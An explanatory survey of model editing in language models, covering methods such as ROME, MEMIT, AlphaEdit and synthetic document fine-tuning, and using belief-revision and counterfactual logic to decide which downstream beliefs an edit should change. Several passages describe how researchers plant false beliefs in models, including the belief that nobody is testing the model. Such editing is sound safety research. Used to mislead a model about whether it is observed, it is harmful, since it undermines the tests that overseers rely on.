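# Specifying which downstream beliefs should change after a targeted edit to an AI

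## What an edit says and what it leaves open

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training it learns many facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France and that the Louvre is a museum there. Some of what it learns is wrong, and some goes out of date. Retraining the whole model to correct one fact is far too expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have looked for ways to change a single fact in an existing model. They call this model editing or knowledge editing. Safety researchers also use it to plant false beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is testing the model, to see how the model then behaves.

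An edit here is a deliberate change meant to alter one fact or one behaviour of a trained model. It changes either the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, or its context, which is the text the model has in front of it when it answers. Because facts depend on one another, a model that now places the Louvre in Rome should presumably change some other answers too, such as which country the museum is in. The scope of an edit is the set of other beliefs meant to change with it, and a downstream belief is any belief whose proper value may depend on the edit. "Belief" means only that the model answers and acts as if something were so; philosophers and engineers still dispute whether models have beliefs in a fuller sense.

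### Facts as triples

Editing research usually writes a fact as a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) of subject, relation and object, here (Louvre, located in, Paris). To find out whether a model holds the fact, a researcher turns the subject and relation into a prompt, "The Louvre is in the city of", and looks at how probable the model makes "Paris" as the next word. An edit request replaces the object:

(Louvre, located in, Paris) → (Louvre, located in, Rome)

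*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives this request as an example of the false facts researchers use to test editing methods. The paper separates requests that modify a fact the model already holds from requests that inject one it lacks. If the relation allows several objects, an injected fact is added to the old ones, so a new sibling for the musician Prince does not replace his other siblings. "Rome" must replace "Paris" because a building stands in only one city, but that rule comes from common sense about buildings and is not part of the triple.

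Triples also have a direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that the models they edited store "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Changing both takes two edits, although a person would call them one fact.

### Ways of making an edit

Several methods find where a model's weights seem to store a fact and rewrite it there. Meng and colleagues developed one of these methods, ROME, from an experiment in which they scrambled a model's internal representation of a subject's name, then restored the internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. ROME treats a weight matrix *W* in one of those layers as a lookup table, in which a vector representing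 the subject (the key) retrieves a vector representing what the model has learned about it (the value). It then adds a small correction to *W* so that the key for "Louvre" retrieves a value that produces "Rome", while changing the other entries as little as possible.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the correction over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once. MEMIT requires that no two requests give the same subject and relation different objects. This rule covers only conflicts among the requests, not conflicts between a request and the model's other beliefs.

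*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a guarantee that an edit will not change the weights' output for a chosen set of keys. It collects the keys of the knowledge to be preserved in a matrix *K*₀ and uses a matrix *P* to project the weight change Δ onto directions that don't affect them, so that (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀. The keys come from about 100,000 Wikipedia triples, which practitioners typically pick at random, so the protected knowledge depends on the sample drawn.

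The guarantee is also weaker in practice. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and then asked it about closely related subjects that the edits should not have affected. The model rated the correct answer as more likely than the edited-in one in 69% of cases, down from 89% before the edits.

The objectives these procedures optimise matter most for scope. Their formulas contain terms for the new fact and terms or constraints that protect old ones, but no term for a fact that should change even though nobody has mentioned it.

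Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new fact. It long had a poor reputation in model editing. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training on each edit until the model had memorised it before moving to the next, which let later edits overwrite earlier ones. When they instead cycled through all the edits repeatedly, as in ordinary training, the success rate of one fine-tuning method on Llama 3 rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

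In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, before the question, and leaves the weights unchanged. It takes little compute and is easy to undo. But *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that when an ordinary model goes along with a false fact supplied this way, it almost always names the prompt as the source.

Synthetic document fine-tuning takes more work. A second language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the new fact were true, and the editor trains the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 documents for each fact and found that the resulting beliefs usually held up when challenged, unlike beliefs planted by prompting or by AlphaEdit. Beliefs in flagrantly false facts remained fragile.

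### The three usual checks

After an edit, researchers normally run three tests. They ask the edited question itself; they ask it again in other words; and they ask about facts that the edit should have left alone. The names vary. The first check goes by efficacy or reliability, the second by generalization or generality. The third tests locality, the property that beliefs outside the scope stay as they were, which many papers call specificity. (To confuse matters, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reserves "locality" for edits that touch only a few of the model's parameters.)

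The choice of unrelated facts makes a large difference to the third check. Meng and colleagues first tried random facts, and plain fine-tuning looked harmless, with the edited GPT-2 XL model getting 23.2% right, against 24.2% for the unedited model. They then built a dataset called CounterFact, which asks about neighbours, meaning other subjects that share the old object. For the Louvre edit, a neighbour would be something else in Paris, such as the Eiffel Tower. After fine-tuning, the model preferred the correct answer for only 40% of neighbours, down from 78% before editing. With ROME, the figure was 75%, and the new fact took effect in all of the direct questions and 96% of the paraphrases.

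That is close to a complete success by the usual standard. Yet a model could pass all three checks on the Louvre edit and still tell visitors to go to Paris to see the *Mona Lisa*, because none of the checks covers the painting's location. Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to test such consequences.

### In scope and out of scope

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard vocabulary for what an edit should change. It defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. For the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", rewordings of the question are in scope. "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" is also in scope, but it is a hard case because it takes a little reasoning. A hard out-of-scope case resembles the edit but doesn't depend on it. For example, an edit to the ship class of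 the USS Lawrence should not change the model's answer about the class of the USS Sumner.

The editing system SERAC stores edits in a separate memory and uses a small classifier to predict whether each new question falls within the scope of any of them. If it does, a second model answers as though the edit were true. Otherwise, the original model answers.

The definition depends on the phrase "true answer". That works well enough for a real change of prime minister, where anyone can look the answers up, but not for the true location of the *Mona Lisa* given that the Louvre is in Rome. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous". They handle this by training the classifier on examples already sorted into in-scope and out-of-scope, so whoever built the dataset decides the scope.

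By 2026, papers still disagreed on how far an edit should reach. *KnowledgeDebugger* describes the goal as encoding the new triple "without changing any other aspect of the model's knowledge". Taken literally, that means an edit that moves a museum to a city abroad must not change which country the model places it in. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts every question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact as in scope. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) sets a still broader goal, a coherent alternative world in which the new fact holds across all related questions.

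### The Louvre in Rome

A small example shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. Suppose that a model holds these six beliefs:

- The Louvre is in Paris.
- Paris is in France.
- The Louvre is in France.
- Rome is in Italy.
- The *Mona Lisa* is in the Louvre.
- The *Mona Lisa* is in Paris.

The edit is "the Louvre is in Rome". Assume also that nothing is in two cities at once, that no city is in two countries, and that whatever is inside a thing is wherever that thing is. "The Louvre is in Paris" has to go. After that, two conflicts remain. "The Louvre is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" cannot both stand, and neither can "the *Mona Lisa* is in the Louvre" and "the *Mona Lisa* is in Paris". Giving up one belief from each pair restores consistency, and there are four ways to do it:

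| What happened | Louvre's country | Rome's country | *Mona Lisa* in the Louvre? | *Mona Lisa*'s city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum and painting are both in Italy | Italy | Italy | yes | Rome |
| Museum is in Italy, painting is in Paris | Italy | Italy | no | Paris |
| Rome is a French city, painting is in the museum | France | France | yes | Rome |
| Rome is a French city, painting is in Paris | France | France | no | Paris |

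Most people would choose the first row and find the last two silly, because moving Rome from Italy to France would disturb many other beliefs. Cohen and colleagues use that move as their example of an edit with very many consequences, from the country of the Colosseum to the language people speak in the city. But the preference for small disturbances is a rule that someone adds to the edit, not part of "the Louvre is in Rome". One might also object that "the Louvre is in France" only ever followed from "the Louvre is in Paris" and should be dropped with it. That may be right, but both sentences probably appeared in the model's training text, and a list of triples does not record which belief depends on which.

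Even "Paris is in France" remains in every row of the table only because of the assumption that whatever the edit does not disturb stays the same.

A specification of scope makes such choices explicit by sorting beliefs into three lists. The must-change list holds the beliefs that have to change, with their new values. The must-stay list holds those that have to remain, and the open list holds those that the edit does not settle. For someone who wants the first row of the table, the lists might begin like this:

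- **Must change:** the Louvre is in France (now Italy); the *Mona Lisa* is in Paris (now Rome).
- **Must stay:** Paris is in France; Rome is in Italy; the *Mona Lisa* is in the Louvre.
- **Open:** what stands on the museum's old site in Paris; how many people visit the museum each year.

Someone who wants the painting to stay behind in Paris would write different lists for the same edit.

Editing methods that do pass changes on to other beliefs also make these choices, sometimes without much notice. In a worked example in *ChainEdit* (2025), the edit gives a girl named Alice a new father, Carol. The system applies a rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, asks the language model for Carol's spouse, gets the answer "Mary", and replaces Alice's mother Rose with Mary. The edit did not require this second change, since many people have parents who are not married to each other, and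 a correction about someone's father usually leaves the mother alone. The paper nevertheless presents the old mother as a logical inconsistency that the edit should have removed.

### The charge of underspecification

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) turn this difficulty into a general criticism of model editing in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They list twelve open problems. Some are about building tests and some are about whether models have editable beliefs at all, but the ones most relevant to scope are about how the task is defined. A typical editing algorithm receives an input, such as "The Space Needle is in", and an output, such as "London". It doesn't receive the source, evidence or surrounding conversation that people use to work out what a surprising statement means and how far to trust it. Because this information is missing, Hase and colleagues call the problem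 "underdefined".

More context would not always settle which other beliefs should change. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both may be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and philosophers have no agreed method for ranking these possibilities. Denying a fact raises the same problem, since a British prime minister who no longer lives at 10 Downing Street could live in many other places. For a drastic edit, such as making a model believe the moon is made of cheese, Hase and colleagues doubt that anyone could even begin to list the consequences. They would still like to test such edits, to check that editing methods can shift a model's most central beliefs.

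The complaint is weaker for everyday updates. When a footballer changes clubs, an editor can look up the downstream facts. It applies in full to invented facts, which make up much of the research data and which safety researchers need for the beliefs they plant. Even there, it is an objection only to requests that state the new fact alone, and the editor can say more. Slocum and colleagues do this by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the new fact holds, before they generate any training documents. One of their false facts is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The edit doesn't specify whether the length of the year changes or something keeps it the same, so the editor has to settle that in the description of the world.

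Anyone who sets out to supply what is missing has a series of decisions to make, and the early ones constrain the later:

1. Say whether the edit corrects an error or reports a change in the world. If the Louvre has always been in Rome, old guidebooks to Paris were wrong; if it moved last year, they were right when they came out.
2. Choose which old beliefs to hold fixed while working out the consequences.
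3. Set a default for everything the edit does not mention.
4. Decide what happens when an edit removes a belief and puts nothing in its place, and how strongly to change beliefs that the edit makes only more or less likely.
5. Write the result down in a form that can guide the edit.
6. Test the edited model, both for the beliefs that should have changed and for those that should not.

Someone writing a behavioural patch, an edit meant to change what a model does in some class of situations, similarly has to decide what else should change. One edit that Mitchell and colleagues tried was the text "Topic: vaccines Sentiment: positive". It made a small chatbot speak positively about vaccines, but it did not specify what the chatbot should then say about a vaccine that does not work.

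## First step: say whether the edit corrects an error or reports a change in the world

The sentence "the Louvre is in Rome" can come up in at least three ways. A historian might announce, "We were wrong, the Louvre has always been in Rome." A newspaper might report that the museum moved to Rome last year. Or a teacher might ask a class to suppose that it were in Rome. As a triple, each request is simply (Louvre, located in, Rome), but the three call for different lists. Suppose, as before, that the editor wants the *Mona Lisa* to stay with the museum:

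| Belief | "It has always been in Rome" | "It moved to Rome last year" | "Suppose it were in Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in France | must change (Italy) | must change (Italy) | must change, within the supposition |
| The *Mona Lisa* is in Paris | must change (Rome) | must change (Rome) | must change, within the supposition |
| The Louvre was in Paris in 2015 | must change (Rome) | must stay | open |
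| Guidebooks from 2015 gave the right city | must change (they were wrong) | must stay | open |
| Old photographs of the Louvre beside the Seine are genuine | open | must stay | open |
| Rome is in Italy | must stay | must stay | must stay |

The correction changes beliefs about the museum's whole history, so photographs of it in Paris now need another explanation. The move leaves that history alone but raises new questions, such as what occupies the old palace. The supposition leaves the museum's past open, since it might have opened in Rome or moved there later. Outside the supposition nothing changes, and the answer to "Where is the Louvre?" is still Paris.

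Most of the false facts used in editing research, such as the Louvre being in Rome, are suppositions that nobody believes. But editing methods install them as plain assertions, so someone has to decide whether the model should treat each one as correcting an error or reporting a change in the world.

### Revision

Logicians call the first kind of change revision and the second update. Revision takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update brings beliefs up to date when the world changes. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) gave the distinction its standard form in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*.

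The main theory of revision dates from 1985 and is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences *K* that already contains everything that follows from it logically. Cn(*X*) stands for the deductive closure of *X*, meaning *X* together with all its logical consequences. Adding a sentence *p* without removing anything gives *K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}). Revising by *p*, written *K* ∗ *p*, may also require the agent to drop something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists six basic postulates for this operation and two supplementary ones about conjunctions:

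| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | The agent believes nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new one imply together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If the old beliefs don't rule out the new one, the agent adds it and drops nothing. |
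| Consistency | *K* ∗ *p* is consistent if *p* is | A possible new belief never leads to a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q* | Wording makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | *K* ∗ (*p* ∧ *q*) ⊆ (*K* ∗ *p*) + *q* | Revising by two facts at once gives nothing beyond revising by the first and then adding the second. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬*q* ∉ *K* ∗ *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) + *q* ⊆ *K* ∗ (*p* ∧ *q*) | If the second fact fits with the result of the first revision, revising by both at once also gives everything that the two steps give. |

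For example, suppose an agent learns that the Louvre is in Rome and that admission is free. If free admission is compatible with what the agent believes after learning that the Louvre is in Rome, then learning both facts together must have the same result as learning the location first and then adding free admission. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that inclusion and vacuity are the special case of these last two postulates where *p* is a trivial truth.

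The postulates settle very little about the Louvre. The old beliefs contradict the new one, so vacuity doesn't apply. Inclusion doesn't help either, because *K* + *p* is now contradictory and a contradiction implies every sentence. When *p* contradicts the old beliefs, the basic postulates let the agent end up with any non-empty set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which *p* is true. All four ways of restoring consistency in the earlier table qualify, including the two that make Rome a French city. So would a story in which the Eiffel Tower has always been in Rome. The postulates on conjunctions link the results of different revisions, so they don't narrow the choice for a single edit. To narrow it, whoever applies AGM has to supply a ranking of worlds by how close they are to the old beliefs.

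The success postulate is the most controversial, because an agent might reasonably refuse to believe some things whatever it hears. Editors usually want it to hold anyway. As Camargo notes, AGM also doesn't capture facts that become true through the revision itself. One such fact is that the model used to give a different answer. If the editor wants the edited model to report this, they have to add it to the must-change list separately.

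### Update

Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to describe update. In the standard illustration, an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. In one case, someone then tells the agent that there is a book on the table. In the other, someone tells the agent that a book has since been put there.

| What the agent thought possible | Told that there is a book | Told that someone has since put a book there |
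|---|---|---|
| Only a book | only a book | only a book |
| Only a magazine | ruled out | a book and a magazine |
| **Conclusion about the magazine** | there isn't one | there may or may not be one |

In the first case, the agent uses the new information to work out which possibility was true. In the second, both possibilities remain open, and the agent works out how the change would affect each one. If there was a magazine, it is still there after someone puts a book beside it.

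In symbols, let ‖*K*‖ be the worlds the agent thinks possible and ‖*p*‖ the worlds where *p* is true. For each world *w*, the ranking ≤<sub>*w*</sub> orders worlds by how plausibly *w* could have turned into them, with *w* itself always first. Then

‖*K* ⋄ *p*‖ = ⋃<sub>*w* ∈ ‖*K*‖</sub> min<sub>≤*w*</sub> ‖*p*‖

which means: take each world the agent thinks possible, find the most plausible ways for it to become a world where *p* is true, and pool the results.

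Update breaks vacuity here. The agent had not ruled out a book, so revision has to keep the belief that exactly one of the two things is on the table. Update drops that belief because it was only about the earlier moment.

The encyclopedia makes this visible by attaching a time to every belief. Revision then adds "there is a book at time 1", and update adds "there is a book at time 2". Only the first, combined with what the agent already knew about time 1, implies that there was no magazine then. An editor can do the same with the Louvre. A correction attaches "in Rome" to every date since the museum opened, and a move attaches it only to dates from last year onwards.

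### What update takes for granted

In 1999 Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern modelled revision and update in a single framework of time, knowledge and plausibility. They concluded that update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence. Boutilier, in *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, had already identified two assumptions by asking which events could explain a reported change. One, which is doubtful wherever change is normal, is that the world staying the same is always more plausible than any change. Under this assumption, a report of something the agent already believes leaves its beliefs as they were.

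The other is that any report could come true from every world the agent thinks possible. Boutilier's counterexample is an employee, Fred, who works in either Purchasing or Finance. A database receives a report that his salary has risen to $90,000, but no one in Finance earns more than $80,000. Update has to keep the possibility that Fred is in Finance, which would take a miraculous change in his pay. The sensible conclusion is that he was in Purchasing all along, which is a revision. So a single report can require both operations, because news about a change can also reveal a mistake about how things were before it.

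Newer versions of update drop this assumption. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) considers a robot told to move a cup to a table and fill it, when the cup may be broken. Standard update can end with a broken cup that is full. Some later alternatives discard the possibility that the cup was broken, or leave the broken cup where it was. Aravanis and Koutras instead weaken the instruction separately for each starting world, so that if the cup is broken, the robot moves it without filling it. The Louvre edit may need similar treatment. A museum's collection can move to Rome fairly easily, but its palace probably can't, so an editor who writes "the Louvre moved" should say whether they mean the collection or the palace.

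### One rule for both

Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, shows that the two operations can share one rule. His example has two separate rooms, A and B, each with a light on a motion-activated switch. The agent believes that the lights are either both on or both off. If a photograph shows that the light in B is on, and nobody has entered either room, the agent should conclude that the light in A is on too. If the agent instead watches a robot enter B and set off the switch, it should conclude nothing about A from this.

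Bonanno's models have three parts: a set of states, a relation that picks out the states the agent thinks possible, and a selection function *f*. For any state *s* and any condition, *f* picks the states closest to *s* in which the condition is true. After a change by φ, the agent believes ψ exactly when, for every state it thought possible, ψ is true in all the closest states where φ is true. The agent therefore comes to believe whatever it already thought would be true if φ were true.

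The two stories differ only in the selection function. When both lights start off, the function picks the closest state where B's light is on. In the photograph story, that is the state with both lights on, because the agent knew the lights matched. In the robot story, it is the state with only B's light on, because the robot did nothing to room A.

Most of the axioms also coincide. The operations differ mainly in when the agent keeps all its old beliefs. Revision keeps them all whenever they are consistent with the new information, while update guarantees this only if the agent already believed the new information. Bonanno argues that both operations amount to working out what one would believe on a supposition, which casts doubt on the usual reading of them as reactions to news. The suppositional reading suits model editing well, because a must-change list is in effect a list of conditionals,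 such as "if the Louvre is in Rome, the *Mona Lisa* is in Rome". The kind of edit determines which conditionals belong on the list.

### Oswald and Kennedy

English often marks the same split with the form of the verb. Philosophers have discussed a pair of conditionals like these since Ernest Adams introduced the example in 1970:

- If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

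Nearly everyone accepts the first conditional, because somebody shot President Kennedy in Dallas in 1963, and if it wasn't Lee Harvey Oswald, it was someone else. The second is much harder to accept, because it requires something like another assassin standing by. Evaluating the first is like revision, since we keep what we know about the crime and look for another culprit. Evaluating the second is more like update, since we start from the world as it was, take away Oswald's act and work out what would have followed.

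If the edit "Oswald did not kill Kennedy" is a correction, "Kennedy was shot dead in Dallas" goes on the must-stay list, and only the killer's identity changes, with the new name left open. If the edit is a supposition, it puts in question whether Kennedy died in Dallas and whether Lyndon Johnson became president that day.

This edit can't report a recent change in the world, because the shooting has already happened. The same is true of edits to where someone was born or who founded a university. For such facts, the editor has to choose between a correction and a supposition.

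### What edit datasets leave out

Few edit requests record any of this. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines the task in a typical way, as replacing "outdated or incorrect information with accurate content". This definition doesn't distinguish outdated beliefs, which were once true, from incorrect ones, which never were.

Hase and colleagues use the term "problem of missing context" for an edit's lack of a source, evidence or surrounding conversation. Their main concern is whether a model should accept an edit, since it should perhaps defer to its developers and resist a stranger's false claims. But a source also helps show what kind of edit it is. A press release about a relocation reports a change, while an erratum in an encyclopedia corrects a mistake. A date would help just as much, but the standard datasets have no field for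 one.

The datasets are also poor tests of correction. Hase and colleagues observe that nearly all evaluations turn true answers into false ones, even though earlier work had found it easier to inject falsehoods than to fix a model's mistakes. They consider testing edits on events from after the model's training data ends, but doubt that such edits resemble the correction of older, misunderstood facts. The distinction between revision and update supports this doubt, because learning the name of a new prime minister is an update, and success at it may be weak evidence that an edit can remove a long-standing error.

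### Edits with dates

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, criticised editing research for failing to distinguish correction from updating, and built a benchmark for updating. Each fact has a start and an end date, so that Barack Obama is president from 2009 to 2017 and Donald Trump from 2017 to 2021. After a single edit with ROME, GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, correctly answered 99.99% of dated questions about the new fact but 2.41% of those about the fact it replaced. The model should have lost the old answers if these edits had been corrections, but losing them is a serious failure when the edit reports a change of president.

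Repeated edits cause the same problem. *RAG or Learning* (2026) describes a model whose editors kept changing its answer about who the world's richest person was. The model named the most recent person regardless of the date in the question.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this in *PRISM Edit*. They examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found that, in the early layers where editing methods usually write, the model's representation of a subject is almost the same whatever date the prompt mentions, and the date has an effect only in later layers. An edit keyed to the subject therefore can't store separate answers for 2023 and 2025 in those early layers. Their method instead writes a single value and adjusts it until the later layers give the old answer for the old date and the new answer for the new one. It also trains the model to give the new answer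 when the question has no date, which is a decision about the edit's scope.

The test of the new method used 1,000 real changes from a new dataset. The edited model got both the current and the historical answer right in 37.4% of cases, against 19.4% for AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the methods that ignore time received the old and new facts as two separate edits. The model answered only 15.7% of the historical questions correctly before any editing and 60.8% afterwards. The edit therefore taught the model much of that history, so the score is weaker evidence of whether an edit leaves existing memories alone.

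Another way to supply the missing context is to explain the change. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters made an unedited model begin its reply with the new answer and then let it continue. For 95.6% of the edits, at least one of its replies then denied that answer and returned to the old one. When they added to the prompt an invented news story explaining the change, the figure fell to 6.6%. They then trained models to answer as if they had read such stories. One model contradicted itself on 5.8% of a set of edits after this training, and on 54.4% when they left the stories out.

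Some of the stories report a change in the world and others correct an error, although the experiment did not compare the two kinds. A story about Scotland's first minister reports a resignation and an election. A story that moves the origin of cricket from England to Australia reports the discovery of documents from the 1790s. The instructions required only a plausible cause, and the automatic checker accepted stories that called the old answer either incorrect or outdated. An editor who leaves that choice to the story-writer may get either kind of edit, along with consequences that nobody requested. For example, in the story that credits ABBA with *The Unforgettable Fire*, U2 recorded the album again afterwards.

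## Second step: choose which old beliefs to hold fixed

The held-fixed beliefs are the old beliefs an editor keeps as premises when working out the consequences of an edit. For example, to get from the edit "the Louvre is in Rome" to "the Louvre is in Italy", an editor must hold fixed the old belief that Rome is in Italy. If the editor instead holds fixed "the Louvre is in France", it follows just as validly that Rome is in France.

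The rule of giving up as little as possible doesn't decide between these two beliefs. Dropping either one restores consistency, and putting it back would restore the contradiction, so neither repair gives up more than necessary. Counting the dropped beliefs doesn't help either, because each of the four repairs of the Louvre example gives up exactly two beliefs besides "the Louvre is in Paris".

A longer list of beliefs might break the tie, but the result would then depend on who wrote the list. If the list adds "the Colosseum is in Italy" and "Italy surrounds the Vatican", moving Rome would mean giving up more beliefs. If it instead adds "the Louvre is the most visited museum in France" and "French employment law covers the Louvre's staff", moving the museum would. A language model doesn't store its beliefs as a list with a definite number of entries, so there is no correct count.

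### Goodman's circle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed this difficulty in 1947 using the sentence "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry, there is oxygen in the room, and so on. The sentence seems true because "it lit" follows from "I struck it", background facts like these, and the laws of nature.

Not every fact can serve as background, though. The match also did not light, and someone who holds that fixed, along with the oxygen, can prove that if I had struck the match, it would have been wet. Goodman therefore allowed only facts that are cotenable with the supposition, meaning facts that would not have been false if the supposition had been true. But that condition is itself a counterfactual, so checking it requires further background facts, which must also be cotenable.

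The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with the example of someone determined to prevent fires, who would strike a match only if it were wet. The match is dry, but it would have been wet if this person had struck it. We can't infer that from facts about dryness, oxygen and friction alone.

An editor is in the same position. The beliefs to hold fixed are the ones that would still be true if the Louvre were in Rome, and those are the ones that belong on the must-stay list. So nobody can derive the lists from the old facts and the new one alone. Someone has to judge at least a few things that would stay the same, and can then derive other entries from those judgments.

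### The closest world

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, starts from a procedure very like editing: add the supposition to your beliefs, adjust the others until they are consistent, and see whether the conclusion is now among them. He notes that there will be more than one way to adjust. To get from what people believe to what is true, he replaces the adjusted beliefs with the closest world, the possible situation that makes the supposition true and otherwise differs least from the actual one. A selection function *f*, like the one in Bonanno's models, picks this world:

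"If *A*, then *B*" is true in world *w* exactly when *B* is true in *f*(*A*, *w*).

Stalnaker puts four conditions on *f*:

1. *A* is true in the world that *f* selects.
2. If *A* is impossible, and only then, *f* selects an "absurd world" in which everything is true.
3. If *A* is already true in *w*, then *f* selects *w* itself.
4. If *B* is true in the world selected for *A*, and *A* is true in the world selected for *B*, the two are the same world.

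Many selection functions meet these conditions, including some that move Rome to France. Stalnaker leaves the choice among them to context.

Even so, the logic has a practical lesson for editing systems that chain rules, as *ChainEdit* does. A later rule may depend on a fact that an earlier step has changed. Stalnaker's example is J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor, because the second conditional assumes he is American and the first supposes he isn't.

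A safer form of the inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* calls limited transitivity, keeps the original supposition at every step. For example, we consider what would be true if Hoover had been born a Russian *and* were a communist. An editor can likewise check each further consequence with the edit still in place. For a similar reason, the consequences of one edit may no longer hold after a second edit. A match that would light if struck would not light if someone had soaked it overnight and then struck it.

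Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, counts "If *A* were true, *C* would be true" as true when some world where both *A* and *C* are true is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where *A* is true and *C* is false. This rule does not require a single closest world. If *A* is impossible, the conditional is automatically true.

Lewis calls this rule only a skeleton, because similarity depends on context. He takes up W. V. Quine's example of whether Julius Caesar, commanding in the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. He would have used the bomb if we hold fixed the weapons of 1950, but catapults if we hold fixed his own knowledge. Quine doubted that the world settles such questions at all. Lewis replies that either answer can be right in a suitable context, though not both at once. Similarly, the guards at a Louvre in Rome might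 speak Italian if museums hire locally, or French if the museum keeps its staff, so the editor has to say which of these beliefs to hold fixed.

### Lewis's ranking

Kit Fine raised an objection to the similarity rule. Most people accept that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fails is far more like ours than a world in ruins. The rule therefore seems to imply that if he had pressed the button, there would have been no war.

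Lewis answers that the relevant kind of similarity must be worked out from the counterfactuals people accept, and that it differs from the kind that first comes to mind. He assumes that the button works perfectly and that the laws of nature are deterministic, so two worlds that obey them are either exactly alike at all times or at none. He then compares four worlds in which Nixon presses the button. He calls a violation of the actual world's laws a "miracle".

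| World | Before the button | After the button | Miracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ | exactly as in fact, until just before | nuclear war | one small one: a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain |
| *w*₂ | different all the way back | different | none |
| *w*₃ | exactly as in fact, until just before | the signal vanishes, but fingerprints and memories remain | two small ones |
| *w*₄ | exactly as in fact, until just before | the signal and every trace vanish, and history resumes exactly | a small one and an enormous one |

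For the accepted counterfactual to come out true, *w*₁ has to be the closest. Lewis gets this result with four priorities, in descending order:

1. Avoid big, widespread, varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, however much people care about them.

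The first priority eliminates *w*₄, the second *w*₂ and the third *w*₃.

The ranking also discourages reasoning back from effects to causes. Lewis's example is Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But someone could argue that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this a back-tracking argument. He grants that it can persuade people for a while, but they soon go back to assuming that the past would have been the same. They have good reason to, because if the supposition could change the past without limit, as in *w*₂, nobody would know enough to work out what else would be different.

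One argument for moving Rome to France starts from the Louvre's history as a palace of the French kings. If the Louvre were in Rome, the kings must have ruled from there, so Rome would be a French city. This argument fails on Lewis's standard reading of counterfactuals, which holds the past fixed.

### The ranking applied to the Louvre

The edit can be read first as a supposition about today. The second priority favours the world that matches ours for longest, so in the closest world somebody moved the museum recently. That world can't depart from actual history at the last moment. Lewis notes that a match a foot from the striking surface could not cover that distance in no time, and he allows a short transition before the supposed event. Moving a museum would take some years. The ranking keeps Rome in Italy, because the move doesn't require a new border, and a world in which France also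 annexed the city would probably have to depart from actual history earlier. The ranking also puts the Louvre in Paris in 2015, which a bare supposition had left open.

The *Mona Lisa*'s location is harder to determine. A world where the curators bring it along and a world where France keeps it can both depart from actual history at the same moment and follow the laws of nature from then on. They differ in particular facts, which count for little in the comparison. The answer depends on what the people in charge were already inclined to do, which an editor may not know.

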